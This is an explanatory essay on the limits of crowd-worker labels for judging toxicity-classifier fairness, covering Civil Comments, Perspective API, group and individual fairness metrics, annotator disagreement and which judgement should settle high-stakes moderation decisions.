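# The limits of crowdsourced labels for judging whether toxicity classifiers are fair

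## How crowd workers' labels become fairness scores

A toxicity classifier is a program that gives a piece of text a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely people are to find it toxic. News sites and social platforms use these classifiers to sort, hold back or remove comments. Companies that build language models use them to clean training text and check the finished model's output. The most widely used definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that builds tools for online discussion. Under the definition in *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a comment is toxic if it is disrespectful, rude or unreasonable and would probably drive somebody out of the conversation.

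No formula settles whether a comment meets that definition, so developers ask people. Many of them are crowd workers, who are paid per task by an online platform or a vendor to label data. The broader term "annotator" covers anyone who labels data, including experts and members of the communities under discussion. Developers use the labels to train the classifier and then to test it. Part of the testing checks fairness, meaning whether the classifier makes more mistakes on comments that mention particular groups, such as gay people or Muslims, than on other comments. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) reported in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* that toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as non-toxic. A platform that suspends accounts based on such scores could wrongly suspend people for mentioning that they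 are gay.

### From a comment to a label

Civil Comments was a commenting plugin for independent news sites. Its comments appeared on about 50 English-language sites from 2015 to 2017, according to the dataset page of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. After the platform shut down in 2017, Jigsaw had crowd workers label its archive. Jigsaw puts the size at about 2 million comments, and *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) gives the exact count as 1,804,875. Researchers have used this set more or less as the default for testing whether toxicity classifiers are fair.

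One of the comments is in *civil comments helm*, a copy of the data for testing language models. Its writer objects that somebody's sexuality has nothing to do with the issue under discussion and adds, "Neither does gay marriage. Don't be so ridiculous."

Each worker who received a comment labeled it "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". The instructions were looser than Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the instructions let a worker label it toxic on either ground alone. This difference could decide how a worker labels the comment about gay marriage, because "Don't be so ridiculous" is arguably rude but seems unlikely to make many readers leave.

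VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reported in 2019 that almost 9,000 people took part. Between 3 and 10 of them saw a typical comment, though a few comments went to as many as thousands. Suppose ten workers rated the comment about gay marriage and six chose one of the two toxic answers. The dataset then stores the fraction, 0.6. Most classifiers and most fairness tests need a yes or a no, so researchers apply a cut-off. *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (Dorner, Peychev and colleagues, 2022) uses the usual one, which labels a comment toxic if more than half of its annotators said it was. This majority vote turns 0.6 into "toxic", and the label doesn't show that four workers saw nothing toxic. If one of the six had not chosen a toxic answer, the fraction would have been 0.5 and the label "non-toxic".

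The label in the dataset is "toxic". Some other comments in the dataset have odder labels. One that urges readers to support transgender people, Muslims, Jews and several other groups and to "defeat Trump" is also labelled "toxic". A message signed "the LGBT community" that tells a police officer to "Get back in the closet!!!" is labelled "non-toxic". People could reasonably disagree about both labels.

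Vendors usually screen workers before they start labelling. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure for a later relabelling of part of Civil Comments. The researchers gave a vendor 50 screening questions. Candidates saw an explanation of the right answer whenever they got a question wrong, and had to maintain at least 75% accuracy to stay eligible. The vendor then took the highest scorers. The researchers left out ambiguous examples about the identity groups under study to avoid teaching workers an answer. Even so, this kind of screening selects people who agree with the requester on the clear cases, so some of the agreement among workers exists before they label anything.

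Workers also decided which groups each comment mentions. For some 450,000 comments, Jigsaw asked them questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?", and they ticked identities on a list. This catches phrases like "same-sex marriage" that a search for identity words would miss. A fairness test on Civil Comments depends on crowd judgement of both a comment's toxicity and the group it mentions. Borkan and colleagues count 10,997 comments that mention homosexual people. By the workers' labels, 28% of these are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments.

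A developer trains a classifier on most of the labelled comments, adjusting it until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, and tests it on the rest. In the version of Civil Comments in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of test sets for classifiers, the training and test comments come from different news articles, so a classifier cannot do well by memorising a thread. But the test labels still come from the same kind of worker following the same instructions. Accuracy therefore measures how well the classifier predicts such workers' votes on comments outside the training set. If the workers consistently misjudge some kind of comment, a classifier that misjudges it in the same way is scored as accurate.

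### Group tests

One type of fairness test compares the classifier's mistakes across groups. In this example, an imaginary classifier scores eight comments. The columns are the crowd's labels.

| | Non-toxic | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that mention gay people | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.9 |
| All other comments | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.85 |

Suppose a site flags every comment that scores above 0.5. It flags one of the two non-toxic comments that mention gay people, so their false positive rate is 50%. It flags neither of the other two non-toxic comments, so their rate is 0%. The false positive rate gap is the difference, 50 percentage points. Raising the threshold to 0.75 closes the gap, but the site then misses the toxic comment that scored 0.6.

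Because the result depends so heavily on the threshold, Borkan and colleagues proposed measures that do without one. They build on the AUC (the area under a standard curve of hits against false alarms). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A value of 1.0 means that every such pair is in the right order, and 0.5 is what coin-flipping would achieve. Borkan and colleagues call the comments that mention a group the subgroup and all the others the background; "positive" means toxic. They then compute the AUC on three selections of comments:

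- Subgroup AUC uses only comments that mention the group. In the example all four pairings of a toxic and a non-toxic comment are in the right order, which gives 1.0.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) sets toxic comments from the background against harmless comments about the group. Three of the four pairings are in order, since the harmless 0.7 outranks the toxic 0.6, and the value is 0.75. A low value warns of false positives for the group.
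- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) sets harmless background comments against toxic comments about the group. It is 1.0 here. A low value warns that the classifier misses toxic comments that mention the group.

Another pair of measures, the average equality gaps, detects score shifts too small to put comments in the wrong order. The gap for non-toxic comments is the probability that a harmless comment about the group scores higher than a harmless background comment, minus one half. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 is ideal. In the example it is 0.5, because both harmless comments about gay people score higher than both harmless background comments. *WILDS* uses a coarser measure. It computes the shares of toxic and of non-toxic comments that the classifier gets right for each of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White), and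 keeps the lowest figure.

Borkan and colleagues tested their measures on two versions of Perspective, Jigsaw's own toxicity classifier. They used about 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, built by inserting 50 identity terms into templates. For "homosexual", the first version had a BPSN AUC of 0.43, which means that a harmless sentence containing the word outscored a toxic sentence without it more often than not. In the sixth version, after Jigsaw had added harmless examples to the training data, the value was 0.91. For "gay", it rose from 0.57 to 0.84.

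Careless labelling does not seem to have caused this bias. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that the team had already audited the labels for accuracy when users found the false positives. A second audit showed that most training comments containing identity terms for race, religion and gender were labelled toxic. Even if each label was right, the collection was lopsided, and the classifier came to treat the terms themselves as a sign of toxicity. Good labels are therefore not enough to make a classifier fair, but checking whether it is fair still requires them.

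All of these measures rely on the table's columns being correct. Suppose the comment that scored 0.7 is the one about gay marriage, and only five of the ten workers who labeled it called it toxic. A sixth vote would move it to the toxic column, and the gap at a threshold of 0.5 would fall from 50 points to zero with no change in the classifier.

Borkan and colleagues assume a test set with reliable labels, but they call this assumption significant and add that it fails in some uses. They have two safeguards. First, their template sentences are meant to be clearly toxic or clearly harmless whatever identity term they contain, so nobody has to vote on them. This works, but only for very simple sentences. Second, each real comment has many ratings, which reduces chance error, such as a tired worker's mistake or a slip of the mouse. But if the worker pool (the people a platform makes available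 for a task, after its filters) as a whole reads a comment differently from the people whose judgement the label should represent, more ratings from that pool would mostly repeat the same reading.

Borkan and colleagues found that both versions of Perspective did worse on real comments than on the templates. They conclude that real data reveals more bias, but grant that it may also be noisier. Errors in the crowd's labels would also lower the scores, and the AUC figures alone are not enough to determine how much of the drop comes from the classifier and how much from the labels.

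### Individual fairness

The other family of tests compares pairs of comments instead of groups. These tests measure individual fairness, the requirement that similar inputs be treated similarly. For toxicity, researchers usually make a pair by taking a comment and changing the group it mentions, as with "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight". If annotators say that both deserve the same treatment, the two comments form a fairness pair. The score is the percentage of fairness pairs in which the classifier treats both comments the same way. Dorner and colleagues trained a classifier on Civil Comments without special measures for fairness, and it scored 82.1%.

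The crowd's toxicity labels are not used directly to calculate this number. A classifier that flagged every comment would score 100%, so Dorner and colleagues also report accuracy against the crowd's labels. The test assumes that its list of pairs is correct, but automatic word-swapping produces many pairs that do not deserve equal treatment. For example, replacing "old" with "gay" in a complaint that a film is "so old" turns a harmless comment into an insult. Dorner and colleagues therefore asked crowd workers which pairs deserved equal treatment and took a majority vote. This means that the individual fairness test depends on crowd labels no less than the group tests do, although its workers judge what fairness requires rather than which comments are rude.

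### Perspective API and the spread of the labels

Most people who rely on crowd labels for toxicity never open a dataset and instead use a classifier trained on the labels. For most of the past decade that classifier was Perspective API, an interface that lets other software send in text and get back a score. Google and Jigsaw launched it in 2017. According to Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, Perspective had learned from hundreds of thousands of comments labelled by human reviewers. *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, a public dataset from the same line of work, shows what that labelling looked like. It contains over 100,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, each judged by several workers on the platform Crowdflower.

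By 2022 the operation was far bigger, with training data of 38 million records in 18 languages, heavily skewed towards English (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022, *A New Generation of Perspective API*). Jigsaw drew the texts from live traffic, translated them into multiple languages and had human annotators label them. It made a test set of 1.3 million records from the same source, and Lees and colleagues call performance on this data their most important measure for comparing models. So the developers chose between versions of Perspective mainly by how well each one matched the annotators' labels.

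At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, according to figures that Hartmann and colleagues collected, and the New York Times and Vox Media had built it into their comment systems. It was free, fast and better documented than most commercial rivals. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that use or study it. Of these, 83 used Perspective as a baseline for comparison with other systems, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to measure toxicity in online discussion, and 29 to filter training text for language models. The remaining 18 were critiques. The split is approximate, because one author sorted the papers by hand and a language model used as a check assigned the same type of use about 80% of the time.

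Hartmann and colleagues argue that this dependence damaged the research. They point out that when researchers checked Perspective against a toxicity benchmark, the benchmark's crowd labels usually derived from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data. Good agreement therefore showed that the classifier followed the scheme, but didn't test whether the scheme captured toxicity.

Jigsaw also retrained Perspective from time to time, without version numbers or a public log of changes, so the same text could get a different score later. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used a later version to rescore *RealToxicityPrompts*, a collection of text prompts for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by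 49%. They did the same for HELM, a benchmark suite for language models, and the toxicity ranking of its 37 models changed. Researchers who compared a new model's score with an older published one may therefore have used scores from two different versions of Perspective.

Outsiders could measure some of Perspective's biases but not explain them. It flagged African-American English disproportionately often and rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. It scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were or how they worked. Hartmann and colleagues note that outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the dialect problem came from the annotators, their instructions, or the texts they labelled. This is a serious gap for a fairness claim, because each cause calls for a different fix.

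The paper's most far-reaching argument, about circularity, is also its least quantified. Developers used Perspective to flag and remove text from language models' training data, and researchers then used it to grade the finished models. If the classifier wrongly flags text in a dialect, the training data will contain less of that dialect, and grading with the same classifier cannot reveal the loss. Each step is plausible, but Hartmann and colleagues say that their evidence for the loop is qualitative, and they did not measure the size of the effect in any actual model. They also warn that the long list of faults does not prove Perspective was worse than its competitors, since Jigsaw published much more for critics to examine.

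Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and reduced demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to study old results, but nobody will be able to use Perspective to score new text.

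The crowd labels will still be in use after the service ends. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on data from three public Jigsaw competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Newer tools such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let whoever writes the prompt define what counts as toxic. For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, and they want any successor to the service to disclose who its annotators were.

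## An example: US workers judge which comments deserve equal treatment

Dorner and colleagues documented the fairness pairs they collected unusually well, and they caution readers against using the labels directly to evaluate fairness in high-stakes applications of toxicity classification. Stakes are high when a decision can deprive someone of their account, income, job, legal status or safety. Yet the researchers relied on these labels in their own test of a fairer classifier, in which the score rose from 82.1% to 96.5%. The paper's appendices and a follow-up study by three of the same researchers contain enough detail to check most of the warning against data.

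### Asymmetric counterfactuals

Swapping "gay" for another group word in "Some people are gay" gives a comment that deserves the same label. Garg and colleagues noticed that this isn't true of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", because only the first is a common insult online. They use the term asymmetric counterfactual for a pair of texts that differ only in the group they mention but may not deserve the same label. The "so old" and "so gay" comments about a film are another example. If a fairness test includes such a pair, a classifier loses points for labeling both comments correctly. Training on the pair can be worse, and Garg and colleagues warn that forcing equal predictions can harm the more vulnerable group because the classifier learns to overlook the insult.

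A rule that finds these pairs is hard to write because the size and direction of the asymmetry depend on the task and on the cultural sensitivities of the people involved. As a rule of thumb, Garg and colleagues focused on non-toxic comments, since a harmless comment usually stays harmless when the group it mentions changes. They admit exceptions, such as a harmless mention of "black power" that becomes "white power". *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, used 34 pairs of neutral terms and assumed that no term interacts in a special way with the sentence around it. Dorner and colleagues instead asked people which pairs deserve equal treatment.

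### How the researchers made the pairs

They started with comments from Civil Comments and rewrote them in three ways.

Word replacement used long lists of terms for each group. A program replaced every term for one group with a term for another. This takes little effort but ignores context, so it turned "white house" into "black house".

For style transfer, the researchers first trained a classifier to recognise which groups a comment mentions. A program then blanked out one word at a time, choosing whichever most reduced the classifier's confidence that the comment mentioned the original group, until that confidence fell below 25%. A second model filled the blanks with text about the new group. This method can change whole phrases and doesn't need a list of every relevant term, but it can also change a comment's meaning. In one comment, it replaced "Christian nation" with "white racist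 nation".

The third method used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers asked it to change which group a comment was about, or to fix a comment's grammar and logic after word replacement. It sometimes dropped most of the content, once reducing a long complaint about an ignorant Hindu nationalist to "A White person."

The resulting pool had 100,000 candidate pairs, with 42,500 from word replacement, 42,500 from style transfer, and 15,000 from GPT-3. The researchers built a separate test pool a quarter of that size.

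### What the workers had to decide

The workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's platform for small paid online tasks. They saw two comments and had to say whether it would be unfair or acceptable for a content moderator to delete one of them but not the other. They could choose among four answers:

- It would be unfair, because both comments ought to get the same treatment.
- Deleting the first comment would be more justifiable.
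- Deleting the second comment would be more justifiable.
- It would be acceptable to delete either one alone.

Only the first answer counts towards making the two comments a fairness pair. A worker could choose it whether both comments were toxic or both were harmless, so the label doesn't show whether either comment is toxic.

For 720 of the pairs, workers gave their own opinion and also guessed what the "average American" would answer. For the rest, including a test set of 500 pairs, they only made the guess. The reference judgement (the judgement that a label is meant to stand for) is American majority opinion, not the workers' own view of fairness or a legal standard. The researchers recorded a few workers' predictions of that majority opinion.

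Workers had to be adults living in the US who had completed more than 5,000 tasks, with 97% of their work accepted. They also had to pass a test, which the researchers added after pilot runs attracted bots, malicious workers and people who misunderstood the instructions. The test had ten hand-written pairs with relatively obvious answers, and candidates had to get nine right. The researchers had first tried such pairs on ten other workers and kept a pair only if at least eight gave the intended answer and nobody made a convincing case against it. Each later batch of eleven pairs contained another obvious one as an attention check, and workers had to explain one of their answers in writing.

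These precautions are sensible. When the follow-up team recruited on Mechanical Turk with a lighter filter, only 140 of its first 500 responses were usable. But this kind of test can also exclude sincere opinions. In the follow-up, 8.5% of workers said that every pair deserved equal treatment, often because they opposed moderation altogether. Someone with that view would fail the original test unless equal treatment was the expected answer for at least nine of the ten "obvious" pairs.

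### How much the workers agreed

The table gives the percentage of individual answers, and of majority votes, in which workers called different treatment unfair. Nine workers judged each of the 720 pairs, and the figures for those pairs reflect the workers' own opinions. Five workers judged each pair in the test set.

| Pairs | Single answers | Majority votes |
|---|---|---|
| 240 from word replacement | 85.9% | 97.5% |
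| 240 from style transfer | 85.2% | 96.2% |
| 240 from GPT-3 | 83.2% | 93.7% |
| 500 in the test set | 70.9% | 78.8% |

Majority voting makes the workers' agreement look stronger than it was. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the nine workers has an 85% chance of calling different treatment unfair on any pair, independently of the others. All nine would then call it unfair on only about 23% of pairs (0.85 to the ninth power), but a majority would do so on more than 99%, so a dataset that stores only the majority's answer would look almost unanimous.

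The actual majorities, at 94 to 98%, were slightly lower than they would have been if workers had dissented independently. The dissent therefore seems to have been concentrated on particular pairs, as we would expect if some pairs were open to dispute. Careless clicking would have spread the dissent more evenly.

The test set was harder, probably because of how the researchers sampled it. The 720 pairs only swapped men with women, Black people with white people, or Christians with Muslims, while pairs in the wider pool could swap almost any group for any other. In one pair, for example, "You boys don't go fishing when you go on those vacations, do you?" became a question to "You Hindus". Workers often rejected pairs like this one, and Dorner and colleagues point out that the new version can read as mockery.

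Asking several people about all 100,000 pairs would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict the workers' answers. They trained it on 5,490 pairs, most of them judged by only one worker, and it predicted equal treatment too often. To correct this, the researchers chose 500 pairs that both the worker and the classifier had marked as deserving equal treatment, but for which the classifier's prediction was especially uncertain, and bought two more answers for each. On 47% of these pairs, both new workers contradicted the original one. The researchers had picked the most doubtful labels they could find, so 47% is not an error rate for the whole dataset, but it shows that one worker's answer about a doubtful pair was little more reliable than chance. Even after the correction, the classifier at its standard threshold identified only 28.6% of the test pairs that did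 not deserve equal treatment.

### A fairer classifier, by one measure

Dorner and colleagues then used the pairs to train toxicity classifiers, with a method from Garg and colleagues called counterfactual logit pairing. Ordinary training penalises a classifier for predicting the wrong label. This method adds a second penalty for scoring the two comments in a pair differently:

total penalty = label error + λ × |score of first comment − score of second comment|

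The scores are the classifier's raw outputs, before it converts them to numbers between 0 and 1. The constant λ determines how much equal treatment counts relative to accuracy, and the main experiments set it to 5. In the results below, balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of toxic comments that the classifier labels toxic and the percentage of non-toxic comments that it labels non-toxic. The individual fairness scores are for the fairness pairs in the test set.

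| Pairs used in training | Balanced accuracy | Individual fairness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 82.1% |
| Word swaps from a list of 50 terms | 87.1% | 92.8% |
| Word swaps from longer lists | 87.2% | 95.8% |
| All 100,000 candidates | 85.9% | 96.5% |
| Candidates that passed the learned filter | 85.9% | 97.4% |

By majority vote, 394 of the 500 test pairs deserved equal treatment. The ordinary classifier treated the two comments differently in about 71 of those pairs, and the classifier trained on the full pool did so in about 14. This is a substantial improvement for a small loss of 2.3 points in balanced accuracy.

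Most of the improvement came from simple word swaps. Filtering the pool with the workers' judgements didn't clearly help, since the difference between 96.5% and 97.4% is within the margin of error. Dorner and colleagues suggest that most candidates were already valid and that the filter missed many of the bad ones. Filtering helped more when they deliberately corrupted the pool with 10,000 pairs that each matched a toxic comment with an unrelated non-toxic one. It then raised balanced accuracy from 71.1% to 79.3%, although the lower figure varied widely between training runs. So in the realistic case the human labels were useful mainly as a test, which is the use the warning is about.

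An appendix to the paper reports how training on the full pool affected differences between groups. The average gap in false positive rates fell from 20.9 to 6.1 percentage points, so the classifier treated harmless comments about different groups more equally. But the average gap in the share of toxic comments caught grew from 5.8 to 15.7 points, and the largest gap between any two groups grew from 13.6 to 56.3 points. A platform that looked only at the individual fairness score would see a clear improvement, even though its classifier had become much more uneven at catching abuse that mentions different groups.

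Asymmetric counterfactuals probably explain part of this. Garg and colleagues had seen a similar trade-off in their experiments. They examined 83 toxic comments that their ordinary classifier caught but their most strongly equalised one missed, and one of the researchers judged that 27 had asymmetric counterfactuals. Such comments are toxic because of the group they name, so a classifier that has learned to ignore group names will tend to miss them.

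### Checking the reasons for caution

Dorner and colleagues' first concern is that a majority vote hides disagreement. They note that other approaches may suit some uses better, such as requiring equal treatment whenever even one participant asks for it, or using jury learning and multi-annotator models, which keep track of individual annotators' views. The choice could matter a great deal. In the illustration above, requiring unanimity would keep fewer than a quarter of the pairs, while requiring only one participant's vote would keep nearly all of them.

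In the follow-up, *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) had 1,000 US workers from Mechanical Turk and Prolific judge the 1,500 most contested pairs, after removing those whose two comments no longer matched in meaning. Mechanical Turk workers called different treatment unfair in only about 56% of their personal opinions. The odds of accepting different treatment were 0.79 times as high for workers whose education ended with high school as for graduates, and 0.81 times as high for independents as for Democrats. Age also had a significant effect, but the paper's table shows older workers leaning towards equal treatment, while its text reports the opposite. Gender, race and LGBTQ+ identity had no significant effect on workers' own opinions.

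These are moderate differences on deliberately difficult pairs, and they could be smaller on ordinary ones. Still, they mean that some of the disagreement reflects who the workers are. This makes it more worrying that, as Lerner and colleagues also observe, a few very active people may have supplied a large share of the answers in the original study, because workers could label as many pairs as they liked.

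Both studies recruited only in the US, so neither can show how people in Nigeria or India would judge the same pairs. They do offer evidence on whether the "average American" is a neutral stand-in for American opinion. In the original study, workers' predictions of the average American's view and their own opinions gave almost the same totals (84.9% and 85.9% for word replacement), perhaps because workers projected their own views onto everyone else. In the follow-up, a worker's two answers matched 90% of the time among people over 67, but only 73% of the time among LGBTQ+ workers. A dataset built only from predictions about the average American, like the original test set, therefore captures less of what LGBTQ+ workers themselves think, even when they take part.

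Dorner and colleagues also say that their participants were not direct stakeholders, meaning people whom the classifier's decisions affect as authors, targets or readers. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a pool of American internet users surely includes people who read news comments and people whom those comments insult. Almost 18% of the workers in the follow-up identified as LGBTQ+. A better objection is that the researchers did not recruit workers for their stake in the outcome, and that a majority vote can override the judgments of those who had one.

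*Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) provides evidence for this version from a related task. It analysed 16,221 US workers' decisions about whether to remove comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. On identical comments, women, Asian, Black and Hispanic workers, and lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) workers asked for removal more often than their counterparts did. Chen and Lee then simulated moderation teams of different compositions and measured how much of the toxicity perceived by each group was removed. When one randomly chosen moderator decided on each comment, LGB users got less protection than other users until LGB people made up roughly 40% of the pool. When five moderators voted, this threshold rose to about 70%. Under the same voting rule, the pool had to be about 60% Black for Black users to get as much protection as white users.

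The voting results rely partly on estimated answers for comments a worker never rated, and they concern whether to remove a comment rather than whether to treat two comments alike. But the pattern suggests that adding a few stakeholders to a crowd and taking a majority vote would change little.

The labels also can't reflect some of what stakeholders know, because the question asks for a judgement "without further context" and workers don't learn who wrote a comment. When a community has reclaimed a slur, the author's identity can be the main thing that separates an insult from a friendly greeting. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, therefore asked annotators two questions about reporting each text, one supposing that its author belonged to the group and one supposing that the author did not.

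The lack of experts in discrimination law and hate speech matters because the law does not always require equal treatment, and experts do not always recommend it. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of a shop that bans employees from wearing anything on their heads. Under US law, the shop may refuse a baseball cap but must make reasonable accommodation for a hijab. They also argue that a false assumption does more harm when it matches a stereotype, so calling a Muslim a terrorist is worse than calling an atheist one. On this view, a moderator might reasonably escalate only the first comment. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 took equal treatment as the goal.

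Dorner and colleagues' workers leaned the other way. They most often demanded equal treatment for swaps between Christians and Muslims, in 88.4% of single answers and 97.9% of majority votes. This does not prove them wrong, because most of those comments presumably had nothing to do with terrorism, and Wang and colleagues themselves present the point about stereotypes as a value judgement that others may reject. But a platform that accepts that judgement, or that has legal duties towards particular groups, cannot assume that a lay majority has taken it into account.

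Replacing the workers with a language model might not solve this. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that models often default to equal treatment because it is easier than working out which group differences matter. Hurried workers may do the same, though neither crowd study tested for this.

Dorner and colleagues recommend adding fairness judgements from stakeholders and experts in the specific application, and expect these people to disagree less than the crowd did. They recruited neither group, so this is a guess that other studies would have to test. It is plausible for questions with a settled legal answer, but less so for insults and stereotypes, where specialists may hold firmer and more divergent views than the public.

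Their final concern is that language and social norms change, so they advise checking periodically whether the labels are still valid. The original study collected its labels only once, so it did not measure change. The follow-up put many of the same pairs to new workers, but it also changed the answer options, which Lerner and colleagues rewrote after concluding from a trial run that the original ones confused people. A difference between the two sets of answers could therefore come from changing norms, different workers or clearer wording. To separate these causes, researchers would have to ask similar workers about the same pairs, in the same words, several years apart. The confusion also means that some of the original disagreement may have been about what the options meant.

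## Stating the decision at stake and whose judgement should settle it

Dorner and colleagues told their workers to predict the average American's opinion, so readers can ask whether that is the right opinion for a given use. Many toxicity labels come without such a statement. An evaluator who wants to rely on them should therefore start by writing down what decision the classifier will feed into, what happens to a person whose text it flags, and whose judgement settles whether the flag was right (the reference judgement). Without a reference judgement, "false positive" has no fixed meaning, because a comment can upset readers without breaking the platform's rules, and can break the rules without breaking the law.

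### Four decisions

| What happens | Reference judgement | Can an untrained worker supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| A news site hides a comment | The norms of the site's readers | Yes, if the worker resembles those readers |
| A platform permanently bans someone who earns a living there | The platform's written policy | No, but a worker trained in the policy might |
| A company reports a user to the police | Criminal law, and whether the threat is credible | No |
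| An employer or visa office screens someone's posts | Employment and discrimination law, or immigration law | No |

Classifiers certainly help hide comments, since news sites built Perspective into their comment systems. Hiding a comment is the only one of the four decisions that isn't high-stakes, because the author loses the audience for one comment and can usually write another. The decision depends on whether the site's readers would rather not see the comment, and lay people who know the site can judge that. "Don't be so ridiculous" might go unnoticed under a political column but seem rude in a support group for bereaved parents.

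Suppose a platform bans a video creator after a classifier flags several comments, and the creator loses a channel and the income from it. This example is invented because outsiders can rarely tell from a news story whether a toxicity classifier, a spam filter or another user's complaint led to a real ban. Whether each comment broke the rules depends on the platform's policy, which may be far longer than any instructions given to crowd workers. In 2021, for example, a whistleblower shared 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook moderators. The platform must also decide whether the violations justify a permanent ban, which can't be determined from a "toxic" label on a single comment.

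Writing down the decision also changes what the evaluator should measure. Suppose the platform bans anyone with three flagged comments in a year, and everyone in two groups of users writes 100 harmless comments that year. The classifier wrongly flags 1% of the first group's comments and 2% of the second group's. If the errors are independent, about 8% of people in the first group and 32% in the second will get at least three false flags and lose their accounts. A test that compares only error rates per comment would show a gap of one percentage point and miss most of this difference.

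Police referrals are better documented. In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) describes how the company reports ChatGPT users to the authorities. Trained staff review automated flags in context and look for an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. In one case, OpenAI passed information about a Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that investigators received only the man's own messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

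Software probably flagged these conversations first, but for signs of violence, not toxicity, and the referral process includes human review. A toxicity label would be a poor substitute, because someone can describe a murder plan politely, and a furious insult may threaten nobody. A crowd worker who sees one message cannot assess whether a threat is credible, and is unlikely to know the criminal law of the user's country. Outsiders also cannot check whether the process is fair, because OpenAI did not publish how many conversations it drew the referrals from or how many referrals led to arrests or charges.

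The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give hypothetical examples of screening. One is software that checks job applicants' backgrounds, including their social network history, and alerts the employer to problems such as "controversial online activity". Applicants with a high risk score may be eliminated before anyone opens their file. Another is a system that attaches a security risk flag to individual travellers while officials process their visas. Neither example mentions a toxicity classifier, but a developer could easily use one to produce such alerts from people's posts.

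An employer needs to know whether a post is relevant to the job and whether the law allows it to count against the applicant, while a visa officer needs to know whether it gives a legal ground for refusal. A crowdworker who labels the post offensive has not answered any of these questions. Treating the label as an answer could also harm some groups more than others, for example if crowdworkers dislike posts about a religion that discrimination law protects.

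### Collecting opinions or applying a rule

The evaluator's choice of reference judgement determines what annotators should do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. In descriptive annotation, researchers ask annotators for their own views and treat disagreement as information about those people. In prescriptive annotation, researchers write one rule and ask annotators to apply it regardless of their own views. Disagreement then means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear.

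To compare the approaches, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether it met the criteria for hate speech. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition.

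| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

From these figures, chance agreement in the personal-view group works out to about 67%, because annotators chose one of the two answers much more often than the other. The observed agreement of 73.9% is therefore only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

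The control group is the most relevant to existing toxicity data. Its annotators were given a definition, but they agreed with each other no more than people who were asked for their opinions. Röttger and colleagues also found no systematic difference in which posts divided each group, and they conclude that people with little guidance tend to fall back on their own views. The workers who labelled Civil Comments also had fairly short instructions, so their labels probably reflect personal views too, although the experiment tested hate speech, not toxicity.

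Such labels don't make a good opinion survey either. Röttger and colleagues estimate that getting a representative picture of opinion on a single text takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators from the population of interest, many more than the number who labelled a typical Civil Comments item. They describe data as an undesirable middle ground when it neither captures a range of views nor applies one rule consistently.

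Descriptive and prescriptive labels support different fairness claims. Good descriptive labels from a news site's readers could support the claim that, among comments these readers accept, the classifier hides those that mention Muslims no more often than those that don't. They could also show whether its decisions match Muslim readers' views as closely as they match other readers' views. Good prescriptive labels could support the claim that the classifier applies the platform's policy as accurately to comments about Muslims as to other comments.

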